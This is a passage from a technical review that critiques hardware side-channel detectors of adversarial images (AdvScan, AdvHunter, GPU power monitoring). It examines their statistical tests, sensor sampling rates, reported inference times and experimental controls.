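Collecting more benign traces would make this worse. With 1,000 correlations per class, the limit shrinks to 0.14 standard deviations, and the test flags 89% of benign inputs. The formula measures how precisely the defender knows the average. More data improves that precision but doesn't make individual inputs vary less.

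The correct test for one new correlation r, given a profile with mean r̄, is

t = (r − r̄) / (s√(1 + 1/n))

The 1 under the square root accounts for the spread of individual values, and the 1/n accounts for uncertainty about the mean. The limit is now 4.68 standard deviations, and about 1 in 100,000 benign inputs falls outside it.

Suppose a class has a mean correlation of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The printed formula flags any value outside the range 0.891 to 0.909, while the correct one flags only values outside the range 0.806 to 0.994.

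Since the reported results include no false positives, Paul and Zuzak probably didn't use the printed formula with n = 100. They may have set n to 1, for the single trace recorded at run time, and taken s from the profile. That would give almost the same limit as the correct test. The paper uses n for both quantities and doesn't specify which test produced the results. It also reverses the inequalities in its formal hypotheses, so a low p-value supports the benign explanation, but the surrounding text makes the intended rule clear.

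Even the correct formula assumes that the distribution is normal far from the mean. The largest of 100 normally distributed values is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The limit is almost twice as far out, where the defender has no data. Paul and Zuzak checked for normality with the Shapiro-Wilk test, which found no clear departure for the class "deer" (p = 0.55), but the test reveals little about the extreme values on which the threshold depends.

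Paul and Zuzak's results for smaller samples are odd too. The p-values rose above 0.05 only with 60 or more correlations, and they conclude that the normal shape is clearer in larger samples. But normal data should pass this test about 95% of the time at any sample size, and non-normal data should fail more often as the sample grows, because the test becomes more sensitive.

### A comparison with Michscan

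*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) had already used the same type of microcontroller and a 10-ohm resistor to detect changes to a model's weights. Michscan runs one fixed input several times and compares the traces with a template recorded before deployment. It uses the Mann-Whitney test, which compares ranks, because the distribution of the correlations was "not fully understood".

With five or ten traces per check, Michscan made no errors in 2,400 cases with altered weights and 800 with the original ones. With three traces, it wrongly reported a change in 26% to 77% of unmodified cases, depending on the model. A valid test with a threshold of 10⁻⁵ should almost never raise a false alarm, whatever the number of traces. Using fewer traces should only make it miss more changes.

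AdvScan has a harder task than Michscan, whose benign traces all come from the same input and differ only because of noise and the state of the device. AdvScan's benign traces also vary with the input, but it still gets almost perfect results from a single trace.

The two systems also filter at different frequencies. Michscan's spectrum had one distinct peak above 0 Hz, at 225 kHz. Its converter took 96 million samples per second, fast enough to record a signal at 26.25 MHz, but Paul and Zuzak reported no peak there. The AdvScan paper doesn't explain the difference. A different clock setting or measuring arrangement could account for it, and repeating both measurements on one board would show which.

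### A narrow filter on a short trace

26.25 MHz is exactly a quarter of the external converter's sampling rate. If the converter ran at four times the microcontroller's clock, the peak would be the clock signal itself. Consistent with this, Paul and Zuzak call 26.25 MHz the "target operating frequency". A clock peak appears for any input, so information about the input would have to come from small changes in that signal.

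The filter leaves little room for such changes. It passes a band 20 kHz wide, and the trace lasts 47.6 microseconds. A signal with bandwidth B and duration T can carry about 2BT independent numbers, here 1.9. After filtering, the trace is therefore close to a plain wave,

A · cos(2πft + φ)

with an amplitude A and a phase φ, which describes where in its cycle the wave starts. Pearson correlation ignores amplitude. For two waves of the same frequency over many cycles, it is

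r ≈ cos(φ₁ − φ₂)

so AdvScan compares little more than the phase of two waves. The filter takes roughly 16 microseconds to respond, so some slow variation in amplitude may survive as well, but most of the detail in the 5,000 samples has gone.

Phase could still carry some information about the input. Data-dependent switching happens at particular moments in each clock cycle, and more switching could shift the combined wave slightly. But the phase also depends on when the recording starts. One cycle at 26.25 MHz lasts 38 nanoseconds, or four samples. Starting the recording one sample late shifts the phase by 90 degrees and reduces the correlation between otherwise identical traces from 1 to 0. A shift of 0.9 nanoseconds reduces it to 0.99.

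This suggests another possible explanation for the near-perfect results. If the experimenters recorded benign and adversarial traces in separate sessions, the detector could have distinguished them by a tiny timing difference between the sessions rather than by the inputs. The paper doesn't describe the recording order. A simple control would be to record genuine images of the target class and adversarial images in the same session, in mixed order, and check that the detector flags only the adversarial ones.

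Timing would also be a problem in deployment. In the experiments, software on the chip sent a trigger signal before and after the layer of interest. A defender running a licensed program they cannot modify may have no such signal. Paul and Zuzak suggest finding the layer by its recurring pattern in a longer trace, a technique other researchers developed for attacks on cryptography, but did not test AdvScan this way. The pattern matching would have to be very precise, because a one-sample error is enough to destroy the correlation.

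### Gated and passive modes

AdvScan can run in two modes. In gated mode, the device withholds the model's prediction until the detector accepts the trace. This prevents the device from acting on a flagged input but delays every prediction. In passive mode, the device releases the prediction immediately while a second microcontroller analyses the trace and raises an alert if it flags the input. This adds almost no delay, but the device may act on an adversarial input before the alert arrives.

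In gated mode, the microcontroller that runs the model can also record and analyse its own trace. That requires adding the detector's code and intercepting the prediction, which may be impossible if the vendor supplies the chip's entire program. Alternatively, an external converter can record the trace and send it to a second microcontroller. Paul and Zuzak calculate the total delay as

max(inference time, capture time) + transfer time + processing time

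Processing takes 1.65 milliseconds, and a trace of 5,000 samples takes up 10 kilobytes. Their results for each arrangement are:

| Arrangement | Transfer speed | Transfer time | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| On chip, STM32F303RC | none | none | 2.623 ms |
| On chip, STM32L562RE | none | none | 2.588 ms |
| External, SPI link | 8 Mbit/s | 10 ms | 12.6 ms |
| External, I²C link | 400 kbit/s | 225 ms | 227.6 ms |
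| External, UART link | 115.2 kbit/s | 868 ms | 870.7 ms |

AdvScan measured inference, capture and processing times with hardware timers, but calculated transfer times from the speed of each link. The totals include inference, so on-chip detection adds only about 1.6 milliseconds. EMShepherd takes 169 milliseconds after the network finishes, although it monitors a different kind of chip.

A passive monitor would have to skip most inputs or discard most of each trace before sending it. At the reported inference time of 0.96 milliseconds, the device could process about 900 inputs while the UART link transfers one trace. Even over SPI, it could process about ten. If the attacker can submit only one image, there is a good chance the monitor would never check it.

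### The on-chip converter is too slow

The on-chip arrangement is the most attractive because it needs no equipment beyond a resistor and its connections, but the built-in converters cannot record the signal that AdvScan uses. Paul and Zuzak ran them at 5.14 and 5.33 million samples per second, close to the 5 million that STMicroelectronics lists for both chips on its product pages, *STM32F303RC* and *STM32L562RE*.

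A converter can correctly record only frequencies below half its sampling rate, here about 2.6 MHz. A 26.25 MHz signal is about ten times that limit. If the converter's input circuit passes the signal, it will appear at a false lower frequency, which is called aliasing. The peak would move to about 0.55 MHz on the STM32F303RC and 0.40 MHz on the STM32L562RE.

Aliasing doesn't necessarily destroy the information in a narrow band, but it mixes that band with noise from many other bands. The defender would need a new filter at the aliased frequency and new profiles to match. The paper describes only the filter at 26.25 MHz.

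The on-chip trace also covers a different part of the computation. At the lower on-chip sampling rate, 5,000 samples take almost a millisecond, about 20 times as long as with the external converter. A millisecond is roughly the reported duration of the whole inference, not just the last layer.

The detection results therefore probably come from the external converter, but the paper's comparison with earlier detectors lists an accuracy of 99.984% next to an on-chip delay of 2.623 milliseconds. A defender would need detection results from on-chip traces before relying on that combination.

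### An inference time that does not fit the model

The paper gives one inference time, 0.9631 milliseconds, but doesn't specify which of the three models it is for. That is too short for a full ResNet-20 on the STM32F303RC. STMicroelectronics lists a maximum clock frequency of 72 MHz for this chip, so 0.9631 milliseconds is at most about 69,000 cycles. A standard ResNet-20 performs about 41 million multiplications for a CIFAR-10 image, so the chip would need to do nearly 600 per cycle. It can do one, or two with special instructions. If the clock ran at 26.25 MHz, as the peak in the spectrum suggests, the chip would need to do almost three times as many per cycle.

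Measurements of other small networks support this. *CMSIS-NN* (2018), which describes a library of fast neural-network routines for these processors, reports 99.1 milliseconds for a CIFAR-10 network with three convolutional layers and one dense layer, on a more powerful processor running at 216 MHz. *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* (2021) reports 85 to 1,387 milliseconds for convolutional networks of various sizes on another STMicroelectronics chip.

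A ResNet-20 might not fit on the STM32F303RC. It has almost 270,000 weights, which at one byte each would slightly exceed the chip's 256 kilobytes of permanent memory, even without any program code.

Paul and Zuzak say that their models come from MLPerf Tiny, a standard test suite for microcontrollers. According to Banbury and colleagues, the suite's CIFAR-10 model is a reduced ResNet of 96 kilobytes, and none of its tasks uses MNIST. *David and Goliath* (2024), which tests attacks and defences on models from the same suite, calls the CIFAR-10 model ResNet-8. Paul and Zuzak may have mislabelled this smaller model as ResNet-20, or heavily compressed a real ResNet-20. But even ResNet-8 would have to perform about 12.5 million multiplications in the reported 69,000 cycles, or 180 per cycle. The reported time is more plausibly that of a single layer or a much smaller model.

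A longer inference time would reduce AdvScan's relative overhead. If the model took 100 milliseconds, the 1.65 milliseconds of processing would add less than 2%, instead of more than doubling the wait. An SPI link could also keep up with the model in passive mode. The error therefore doesn't count against the detector's speed, but it leaves doubt about which model produced the CIFAR-10 results.

### An attacker who only weakens the perturbation

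Paul and Zuzak also tested an attacker who knows the threshold and can see the detector's p-values. The attacker starts with a large perturbation and reduces its strength until AdvScan no longer flags the input. For FGSM and PGD, the limit ε falls from 0.5 to 0.1, then to 0.05, 0.01 and below. For C&W, the constant c falls in similar steps from 5. Paul and Zuzak then checked whether the model still misclassified the unflagged input.

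AdvScan reports that whenever a perturbation was weak enough to escape the detector, it was also too weak to change the model's prediction. The paper gives the number of runs for each attack as 20,500 in one sentence and 500 in another. The runs started from only one representative image from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, so even thousands of repetitions would be little evidence of how the detector handles other images.

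It is also unclear how much the attacks varied within those runs. Paul and Zuzak say that random perturbations made the runs end at different strengths, but FGSM as they define it always produces the same perturbation for a given image, model and ε. Unless they added randomness that the paper doesn't describe, repeated FGSM runs would differ only through noise in the power measurement.

The test rules out only one simple strategy. The attacker varies the strength of a standard attack but never searches for a perturbation with a normal-looking trace. Very strong perturbations may produce class scores more extreme than those of any real image, and very weak ones leave the original label unchanged. An image that evades the detector could lie between these extremes, and the steps in strength are wide enough to miss it. Evasion could also require changing the image in a different direction, which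 adjusting the strength would never do.

Paul and Zuzak's threat model allows for an attacker who has the weights. Such an attacker could search directly for an input that evades detection by imitating the activations of the target class. AdvScan may be easier to evade this way than EMShepherd, because only the inputs to the last layer have to match. That layer would then do the same arithmetic as for a genuine member of the class, and its power trace should look the same apart from noise.

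## AdvHunter: processor performance counters

EMShepherd and AdvScan need a probe or a resistor, and a converter fast enough to keep up with the chip. An ordinary processor has built-in hardware performance counters, which are registers that count low-level events while a program runs, such as executed instructions, mispredicted branches and cache misses. Manufacturers include them mainly so that programmers can find out why their code is slow.

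*AdvHunter* (Alam and Maniatakos, 2024) uses these counters to detect adversarial examples. It assumes hard-label access, so the defender can submit inputs and see the predicted class, but not the class scores or the network's internals. The defender also has no part in training the network. In related work from the same year, Alam and Maniatakos, with Yue Wang, applied performance counters to backdoor attacks, in which a particular trigger in the input sets off a hidden weakness in the network.

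### Totals instead of traces

A counter gives one total for the whole inference. Suppose one image activates 600 neurons in the first layer and 400 in the second, and another activates 400 in the first and 600 in the second. If every active neuron causes the same number of events, both images produce the same total. A power trace could distinguish the two images because the layers run at different times.

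A processor also has only a few counter registers, so it can count only a few kinds of event at once. To count more, the defender has to run the input again or switch the counters between events and have software estimate the missed part of each count.

Counts vary even when the input stays the same. Other programs push data out of the shared cache, the operating system interrupts the inference, and the program's data may sit in different parts of memory each time it starts. Averaging repeated readings reduces this noise. If a single reading has a standard deviation of σ, the average of n independent readings has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For example, if the noise is 2% and an adversarial example changes the count by 1%, the change is half a standard deviation for one reading and two standard deviations for the average of 16. Each check then requires 16 inferences instead of one.

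Averaging repeated readings does not reduce real differences between benign inputs. If readings for images of the same class typically differ by 3%, a 1% change stays well inside the normal range however many times the defender repeats the measurement.

Counters are also less isolated from other software than an external probe is. Malicious software with enough privileges on the same machine can manipulate the readings, and even an ordinary program can increase cache misses by competing for the cache.

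### A mixture model of normal counts

AdvHunter uses Gaussian mixture models to separate adversarial examples from benign inputs. Such a model describes a distribution as a weighted sum of several bell curves. With hard-label access, a defender can fit one model for each predicted class y and each event. The probability density of a count c is then

p(c | y) = Σₖ πₖ · N(c; μₖ, σₖ²)

where curve k has mean μₖ, standard deviation σₖ and weight πₖ, and the weights add up to 1. The usual fitting method alternates between estimating which curve each benign count belongs to and recalculating the curves.

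A mixture helps when a class contains distinct kinds of image, such as 7s written with and without a crossbar. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and cause about 1.04 million and 1.00 million cache misses, each with a standard deviation of 5,000. A single normal distribution, which AdvScan uses for each class, could not represent the gap between them. It would peak at 1.02 million, making that count look the most typical. In the mixture, 1.02 million lies four standard deviations from both centres, and its density is about 1,500 times lower than at either centre.

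The defender can score each input by −log p(c | y), which is high when the count is unusual for the predicted class, and flag scores above a threshold. The defender can set this threshold at the 99th percentile of scores on held-out benign inputs, which gives a false-positive rate of about 1% for that event. If the detector uses five events and flags an input when any one event's score exceeds its threshold, the overall false-positive rate can reach 5%.

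A mixture of three curves is more flexible than a single curve, but it has eight free parameters instead of two. If it is fitted to only a few images, it may describe those images rather than the class. As with the other detectors, the defender therefore needs more benign inputs than for a simple average.

### How activations could change the number of cache misses

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. When the processor needs data that isn't in the cache, it counts a miss and fetches the block containing that data, called a line, from slower memory. A line is usually 64 bytes, enough for 16 weights of 4 bytes each.

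The addresses a program reads don't normally depend on the numbers stored there. Multiplying a weight by 0.3 requires the same memory access as multiplying it by 0.8. Activations can affect cache misses only if the program uses their values to decide what to read. Code that skips zeros does this, because it doesn't fetch the weights that a zero activation would multiply.

A dense layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has 67 megabytes of weights, more than most processor caches can hold. If the program stores the 4,096 weights for each input together, they fill 256 cache lines. An image that activates 1,000 of the inputs requires 256,000 lines, and one that activates 1,100 requires 281,600. The second image therefore needs 10% more data from memory, which should increase the number of cache misses.

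Storage order can remove most of this difference. Suppose the program instead stores the weights for each output together, so that a line holds weights for 16 neighbouring inputs. It can then skip a line only if all 16 inputs are zero. If zeros occur independently, that happens for about 1.1% of lines with the first image and 0.7% with the second. The amount of data read then differs by only half a percent, even though the program skips the same multiplications as before.

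Skipping weights may also prevent few last-level cache misses if the network is small. LeNet-5 has about 60,000 weights, or a quarter of a megabyte, which can stay in a desktop processor's cache from one inference to the next. Convolutional layers use the same small filters many times, so skipping zeros in them saves more arithmetic than memory traffic. Many processors also fetch cache lines before the program needs them, and some cache-miss events don't count those fetches.

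An optimised library for dense matrices usually does every multiplication, including those by zero. This is often faster because checking each value for zero takes time and interrupts the vector instructions that process many numbers at once. In the example, such a library would read all 1,048,576 lines for both images. The activations would still affect the power draw, but not the sequence of addresses.

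Activations can also affect the counters through branches. A simple implementation of ReLU tests whether each value is negative and jumps to different code if it is. The processor predicts the result of each test, and an irregular pattern of positive and negative values causes more wrong predictions. Optimised code avoids this by using a "maximum" instruction, which needs no jump.

This is how the counts should respond to a change in activations, apart from noise:

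| Event | Code that skips zeros | Dense code, ReLU with a jump | Dense code, ReLU without a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | changes | may change slightly | fixed |
| Mispredicted branches | changes | changes | fixed |
| Cache misses | changes if the weights exceed the cache | fixed | fixed |

Given the table, one easy way to check whether a detector relies on sparsity is to test it with instruction counts as well as cache misses. Code that skips zeros executes fewer instructions, and instruction counts usually vary less between identical runs than cache misses do. If the detector works because of sparsity, instruction counts should also be a good signal. A detector that works with cache misses but not with instruction counts is probably responding to something other than sparsity.

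Another paper, *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks*, gives evidence that cache activity can reveal something about the input. It describes an attacker who runs a program on the same machine as the network and infers the labels of unknown inputs. The attacker uses Flush+Reload, which removes a shared line from the cache and later times a read of it to see whether the network's program has used it since. This gives much more detail than a total number of misses, because it reveals which parts of that program ran and when. The attack therefore supports the general idea behind AdvHunter but doesn't show that miss counts are enough.

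### What 99.25% and 98.74% measure

Later papers give two different accuracies for AdvHunter. The first is in *Multi-Layer Adversarial Detection for Ship Segmentation on NVIDIA Jetson Orin*, where Bouhlal and Brust write that monitoring cache misses gave "up to 99.25% detection accuracy", so the figure is a maximum for one event, not an average over all the networks and attacks.

The second comes from a table in which Paul and Zuzak compare AdvScan with earlier detectors. The table lists a "detection accuracy" of 98.74% for a system that appears to be AdvHunter, but does not name an event, dataset or attack. The figure may be a detection rate, as EMShepherd's "> 90%" in the same column seems to be, or the share of all inputs, benign and adversarial, that the detector classified correctly. It is also possible that 98.74% is an average and 99.25% is a best case.

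The table also marks this system as unable to run on the chip it monitors. If the entry is AdvHunter, that mark is hard to justify, because a processor can read its own counters, although a given device may not have enough spare time and memory to do so.

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the mix of benign and adversarial inputs. In a test with 5,000 of each, an accuracy of 99.25% means 75 errors. These could all be false alarms, for a false-positive rate of 1.5% and a detection rate of 100%, or all misses, for a false-positive rate of 0% and a detection rate of 98.5%. Accuracy is even harder to interpret when most inputs are of one kind. On AdvScan's test set, which was probably almost all adversarial, a detector that flagged every input would be 98.0% accurate.

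Such high accuracy also raises the same question about misclassified benign inputs as AdvScan's results. If the monitored network were 93% accurate, it would misclassify 350 of the 5,000 benign inputs in such a test, but a detector with 99.25% accuracy could flag at most 75 of them.

### A study that found no pattern

Derasari, Koppineedi and Venkataramani examined the same question four years before AdvHunter in a four-page IEEE conference paper, *Can Hardware Performance Counters Detect Adversarial Inputs?* (2020). According to Bouhlal and Brust, they generated adversarial examples by FGSM with a perturbation of 0.01 and found no robust pattern in the processor's counters that distinguished them from normal inputs. Some counters changed by about 1%, but the changes were too inconsistent and statistically weak to be useful for detection. Bouhlal and Brust describe the published results on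 hardware metrics as inconsistent, and their own readings of power and utilisation on an NVIDIA board did no better than chance.

The two findings don't strictly contradict each other, because 99.25% is a best case and a detector may work well in one configuration but fail in another. But the gap between near-perfect detection and no usable pattern is large enough to need an explanation, and several are possible.

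One is the strength of the attack. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of 0.01 changes each pixel by about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale of an ordinary image file. FGSM takes only one gradient step, so many of the resulting images may keep their correct label, especially simple images such as digits. These images have no class mismatch, so counting them as adversarial would dilute any real signal, and a detector would be correct not to flag them.

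The comparison may also have hidden the signal. In a network with two classes, images of one class might cause 1.00 million cache misses and images of the other 1.04 million. If an attacker gets equal numbers of each misclassified as the other, with changes too small to affect the counts, the benign and adversarial images both average 1.02 million, and comparing the two groups shows no difference. Comparing each adversarial image with benign images of its predicted class would show a difference of about 4%, upward for one class and downward for the other. If Derasari and colleagues compared the groups without separating the predicted classes, they would have found small and inconsistent changes.

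The software could matter more than the choice of attack or statistical model. If a library reads the same addresses for every input, the number of cache misses contains no information about activations, so a study using it should find only noise. A study using code that skips zeros could find a strong signal if the network is large enough and its weights are in a suitable order. Processor cache size would also contribute to the difference between their results.

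Fourth, a positive result could come from how the experimenters handled the images. If the counters run while the program opens and decodes an image file, they also count that activity. Adversarial noise makes an image harder to compress without loss, so its file is larger and reading it touches more memory. Running benign and adversarial images separately could also produce a difference, because data may occupy different parts of memory in each run and compete for different parts of the cache. Either effect could give a detector high accuracy even if the network's activations contributed nothing to the difference.

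The second explanation fits the negative study best, because it accounts for both the small size of the changes and their inconsistency. But it can't explain why AdvHunter did so well unless AdvHunter's software also made memory accesses depend on the activations. General-purpose processors, unlike some accelerators, have no counter for zero activations, so detection on them depends on this indirect link between activations and memory accesses.

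A direct test of whether sparsity causes the cache-miss signal would be to run two versions of one network, one that skips zeros and one that performs every multiplication, on the same images in shuffled order. The images should be loaded into memory before the counters start. If detection by cache misses works only in the version that skips zeros, sparsity is the likely cause. If it works equally well in both, the signal must have another cause, and a defender would have little reason to expect detection to keep working after a software change.

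## GPU power and utilisation readings

A GPU's built-in sensors measure its power draw and temperature while it runs, and the driver reports its clock speed and how busy it is. As with performance counters, a detector can read these values using only a program on the same machine.

In *Detect Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks With GPU Monitoring*, Zoppi and Ceccarelli (2021) could often tell from a GPU's readings that it was processing a stream of adversarial images. Bouhlal and Brust, at the German Aerospace Center (DLR), tried to detect single adversarial images on a smaller NVIDIA board but did no better than chance.

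### The Florence study

Zoppi and Ceccarelli, at the University of Florence, used nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that comes with NVIDIA's drivers. On their Quadro RTX 5000 card, five queries returned 104 values in total. Most were empty or never changed, so the researchers kept 12. Memory use was one of the constant values, although Deng and colleagues had reported spikes in it during attacks in an earlier study of self-driving models. Power draw was the most informative of the 12, but even its information gain, which measures how much a reading reduces uncertainty about the label, was low.

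The 14 attacks came from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, an open-source library. Eight of them, including PGD, DeepFool and two versions of C&W, need access to the network. The other six don't. One of these, SimBA, adds or subtracts randomly chosen patterns. The attacks targeted 12 networks, four each for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (a set of 96 × 96 colour photographs).

Each network classified either clean or adversarial images for 15 seconds while the monitor logged a row of readings about every 30 milliseconds. The experimenters dropped the first and last 50 of the roughly 500 rows, paused for two seconds, then switched to the other kind of image. They repeated this cycle up to 30 times and aimed for about 800,000 rows per network.

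The detector is a neural network trained on rows labelled "legitimate" or "adversarial", so unlike EMShepherd and AdvScan, it needs examples of attacks. It also doesn't receive the predicted class, so it can't compare an image with others assigned to the same class.

When all attacks were mixed, with equal numbers of clean and adversarial rows, detection accuracy was above 70% for the MNIST networks and peaked at 81%. It was 67% and 65% for two of the CIFAR-10 networks, and it dropped on STL-10 as well. Single attacks were easier to detect. On MNIST, accuracy was above 80% in most cases, with peaks above 90% for DeepFool, SimBA and two others. The L∞ version of C&W also exceeded 90% on three CIFAR-10 networks. In the worst cases, accuracy was below 60%.

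Bouhlal and Brust summarise these results as 80–90% for attacks such as DeepFool and SimBA on MNIST, and 65–70% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. The original paper only partly supports this. The 80–90% range is for single attacks and slightly understates the highest results, while the 65–70% range matches the CIFAR-10 results for all attacks together. The MNIST results for all attacks together are about 70–81%, so the summary overstates the gap between the datasets for those two CIFAR-10 networks.

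Even 81% accuracy is too low for a detector that judges each row separately. If errors are equally common for clean and adversarial rows, 19% of clean rows raise a false alarm, or about six per second at 33 rows per second. The monitor could wait for many suspicious rows before raising an alarm, but that only works if the attack lasts long enough.

### Failed attacks were as easy to detect

Zoppi and Ceccarelli ran the test twice, once with all the altered images and once with only those that changed the network's prediction to a wrong class. The accuracies were almost the same. They conclude that an attack changes the GPU's behaviour whether or not it succeeds.

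This doesn't fit the class-mismatch hypothesis. PGD barely lowered the accuracy of several of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Most of the images it produced against those networks were still classified correctly, so the detector must have responded to something other than a class mismatch.

The images' pixel values may explain why detection worked better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and why it didn't matter whether an attack succeeded. An MNIST digit sits on a large, uniform black background, and an attack that scatters small changes across it makes the network process more varied numbers, which can change the power draw. Photographs already contain varied pixels, so the same attack would make less difference. This explanation would also fit the very high accuracy on entirely black or white images, which the experimenters included as extreme cases. Zoppi and Ceccarelli instead attribute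 the drop on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 to the larger number of features and weights in those networks.

The way they split the data may also have inflated the results. They shuffled the rows before dividing them into training (50%), validation (20%) and test (30%) sets, so rows from the same 15-second block could end up in both the training and test sets. Such rows share temperature and other temporary conditions.

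Some rows may share the same power reading. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 NVIDIA GPUs and found that Turing cards, including the Quadro RTX 5000, update their power reading only every 100 milliseconds. At one row every 30 milliseconds, each reading appears in about three rows. If half the rows are randomly assigned to training, a test row with two such copies has a 75% chance (1 − 0.5²) of having at least one in the training set. A detector could then score well by memorising which readings occurred during adversarial blocks.

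Memorisation is unlikely to explain everything, because it should have helped about as much on CIFAR-10 as on MNIST. Training on some blocks and testing on separate ones would check this. Zoppi and Ceccarelli have published their logs, so the check needs no new measurements if the files preserve the order of the rows.

### One reading covers many layers

A neural network layer typically takes between a few microseconds and a few milliseconds to run on a GPU. If a network has 50 layers and runs in 5 milliseconds, each layer takes 100 microseconds on average, and a detector that looks for unusual activity in particular layers needs several measurements in that time.

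Built-in sensors are much slower than that. Van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues (2025), in *PowerSensor3*, put the time resolution of NVIDIA's GPU power sensors at about 10 readings per second, and that of the sensor in the Jetson AGX Orin, the board in the DLR study, at about 0.1 seconds. PowerSensor3 is their own external device, which costs less than €100 in parts and takes 20,000 readings per second. The table compares these rates with those of the probes in earlier experiments:

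| Source of readings | Time between readings | Readings in a 5 ms inference |
|---|---|---|
| EMShepherd's oscilloscope, at 2 GHz | 0.5 ns | 10,000,000 |
| AdvScan's external converter | 9.5 ns | 525,000 |
| PowerSensor3 | 50 µs | 100 |
| DLR log | 10 ms | 0.5 |
| Florence log | 30 ms | 0.17 |
| Built-in power sensor | about 100 ms | 0.05 |

A program can read the same sensor value many times before it changes, so the logs seem to update faster than the sensors do. Bouhlal and Brust set tegrastats, NVIDIA's monitoring tool for Jetson boards, to an interval of 10 milliseconds. NVIDIA says the default is one second, and its *Tegrastats Utility* page describes the setting as the time between log prints. Changing it doesn't make the power sensor update faster, so about ten consecutive lines may contain the same reading.

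Averaging power over a period longer than the inference shrinks an already small difference. Suppose a GPU draws 15 watts during a 20-millisecond inference, and an adversarial image raises this by 1%, or 0.15 watts. If the GPU is idle before and after, the average over 100 milliseconds rises by 0.03 watts. A background process that draws 1 watt for 3 milliseconds raises the average by the same amount.

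In the Florence experiments, by contrast, adversarial images kept the GPU busy throughout each block, so averaging didn't dilute the difference in this way. Zoppi and Ceccarelli acknowledge that their monitor would miss a few adversarial images scattered among clean ones. They suggest using it where an attack lasts for many frames, such as when a car's camera repeatedly captures a traffic sign with an adversarial patch. They also expect larger images to help, because an average GPU may process only 10 to 30 per second. But at 30 per second, each image takes 33 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond reading still covers three.

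Yang and colleagues found that the newer A100 and H100 GPUs average power over only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. A 5-millisecond inference that starts at a random moment has a 70% chance of falling entirely within the other 75 milliseconds and having no effect on the reading.

An external sensor such as PowerSensor3 could measure power during millisecond-long layers, but noise limits it too. In a test of a 12-volt module, the noise had a standard deviation of 0.72 watts at 20,000 readings per second and 0.16 watts after averaging down to 1,000 readings per second. The lower noise level is still about as large as the 0.15-watt difference in the example. A defender would have to repeat the inference and average the traces to see that difference clearly in one layer.

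Researchers who measure the energy use of GPU programs work around slow sensors in a similar way. The software that van der Vlugt and colleagues used, for instance, runs a program continuously for one or two seconds when it relies on a built-in sensor. Checking one image this way would take 200 to 400 repetitions of a 5-millisecond inference.

### The DLR study compares three kinds of evidence

Bouhlal and Brust monitored a network that finds ships in satellite images. It performs segmentation, which means that it gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a ship. They ran it on 10,000 clean images and on ten altered versions of each, and collected three groups of features:

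- Image features describe the picture itself, including its brightness, edges, texture and frequency content, and how much it changes under JPEG compression.
- Profiling features combine statistics about the network's output, such as the mean and maximum ship probability, with the running times of its operations.
- Hardware features come from tegrastats and include memory use, processor load, temperatures and power draw.

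For each alteration, they trained separate classifiers on each group of features to distinguish altered images from clean ones, using 14,000 images for training and 6,000 for testing. The table gives the AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random altered image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

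| Alteration | Image | Profiling | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, ε = 0.02 | 1.000 | 0.710 | 0.493 |
| PGD, ε = 0.1 | 1.000 | 0.889 | 0.489 |
| Random noise, weaker | 1.000 | 0.530 | 0.507 |
| Random noise, stronger | 1.000 | 0.654 | 0.492 |
| Blur, weaker | 1.000 | 0.530 | 0.500 |
| Blur, stronger | 1.000 | 0.568 | 0.484 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 1% setting | 1.000 | 0.587 | 0.490 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise, 9% setting | 1.000 | 0.891 | 0.501 |
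| Negative, factor 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.521 | 0.487 |
| Negative, factor 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.528 | 0.491 |

Only FGSM and PGD are optimised against the network. The other eight alterations, which Bouhlal and Brust call black-box attacks, add noise, blur the picture or invert its colours without searching for a change that fools the network. Salt-and-pepper noise, for example, turns random pixels white or black. Some of the changes are also easy to see. Inverting the colours produces an obvious photographic negative, and a PGD limit of 0.1 allows each pixel to change by about 25 levels out of 255.

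The perfect image scores are less impressive because a blurred satellite picture is easy to recognise, especially for a classifier trained on the same kind of blur. For FGSM, the classifier caught 2,994 of 3,000 altered images and wrongly flagged 14 of 3,000 clean ones, but it had trained on FGSM images with the same ε. The study didn't include the minimal-change attacks DeepFool and C&W. Bouhlal and Brust cite earlier work in which frequency features were less successful against those two attacks.

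The error from recompressing an image as a JPEG was especially useful for detecting FGSM. If the clean images had been JPEG-compressed before the attack changed their pixels, the classifier may also have been detecting damage to the traces of that compression. Saving the altered image as a JPEG again might weaken this clue.

The profiling scores provide little evidence for a side channel, because the most useful features in the three highest-scoring cases were statistics about the ship probabilities, which are part of the network's output. The running times were less informative. PGD can make the network miss ships entirely, so a difference in the output is unsurprising.

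The hardware features failed for every alteration. For FGSM, the classifier flagged 1,430 of the 3,000 adversarial images and 1,458 of the 3,000 clean ones. Bouhlal and Brust also planned to test the three groups together, but they report scores only for each group alone. In this test, the hardware features could hardly have improved on the image features, which already had an AUC of 1.000.

Bouhlal and Brust suggest two reasons for the failure. Small changes to an image may barely affect the hardware, and tegrastats measures the entire board, including every background process. In an extreme case of such interference, *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (2026) recorded 99% utilisation on a GPU that should have been idle, because other users of the shared computing cluster were running jobs on it. The researchers then switched to exclusive access.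 They took ten readings per second to distinguish whole workloads, such as training and memory attacks.

The slow power sensor is probably a third reason. Bouhlal and Brust started tegrastats just before each inference and stopped it just afterwards, so many images may have had at most one new power reading. In that case, features such as the standard deviation of the power draw contain little information about the inference.

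### Warm-up can look like an attack

At first, Bouhlal and Brust processed all the images of one kind before moving on to the next. They noticed that the GPU warmed up and its memory filled during these long runs. Both the operating system and the GPU software keep data in memory for reuse, and this data sometimes grew enough to stall the processing.

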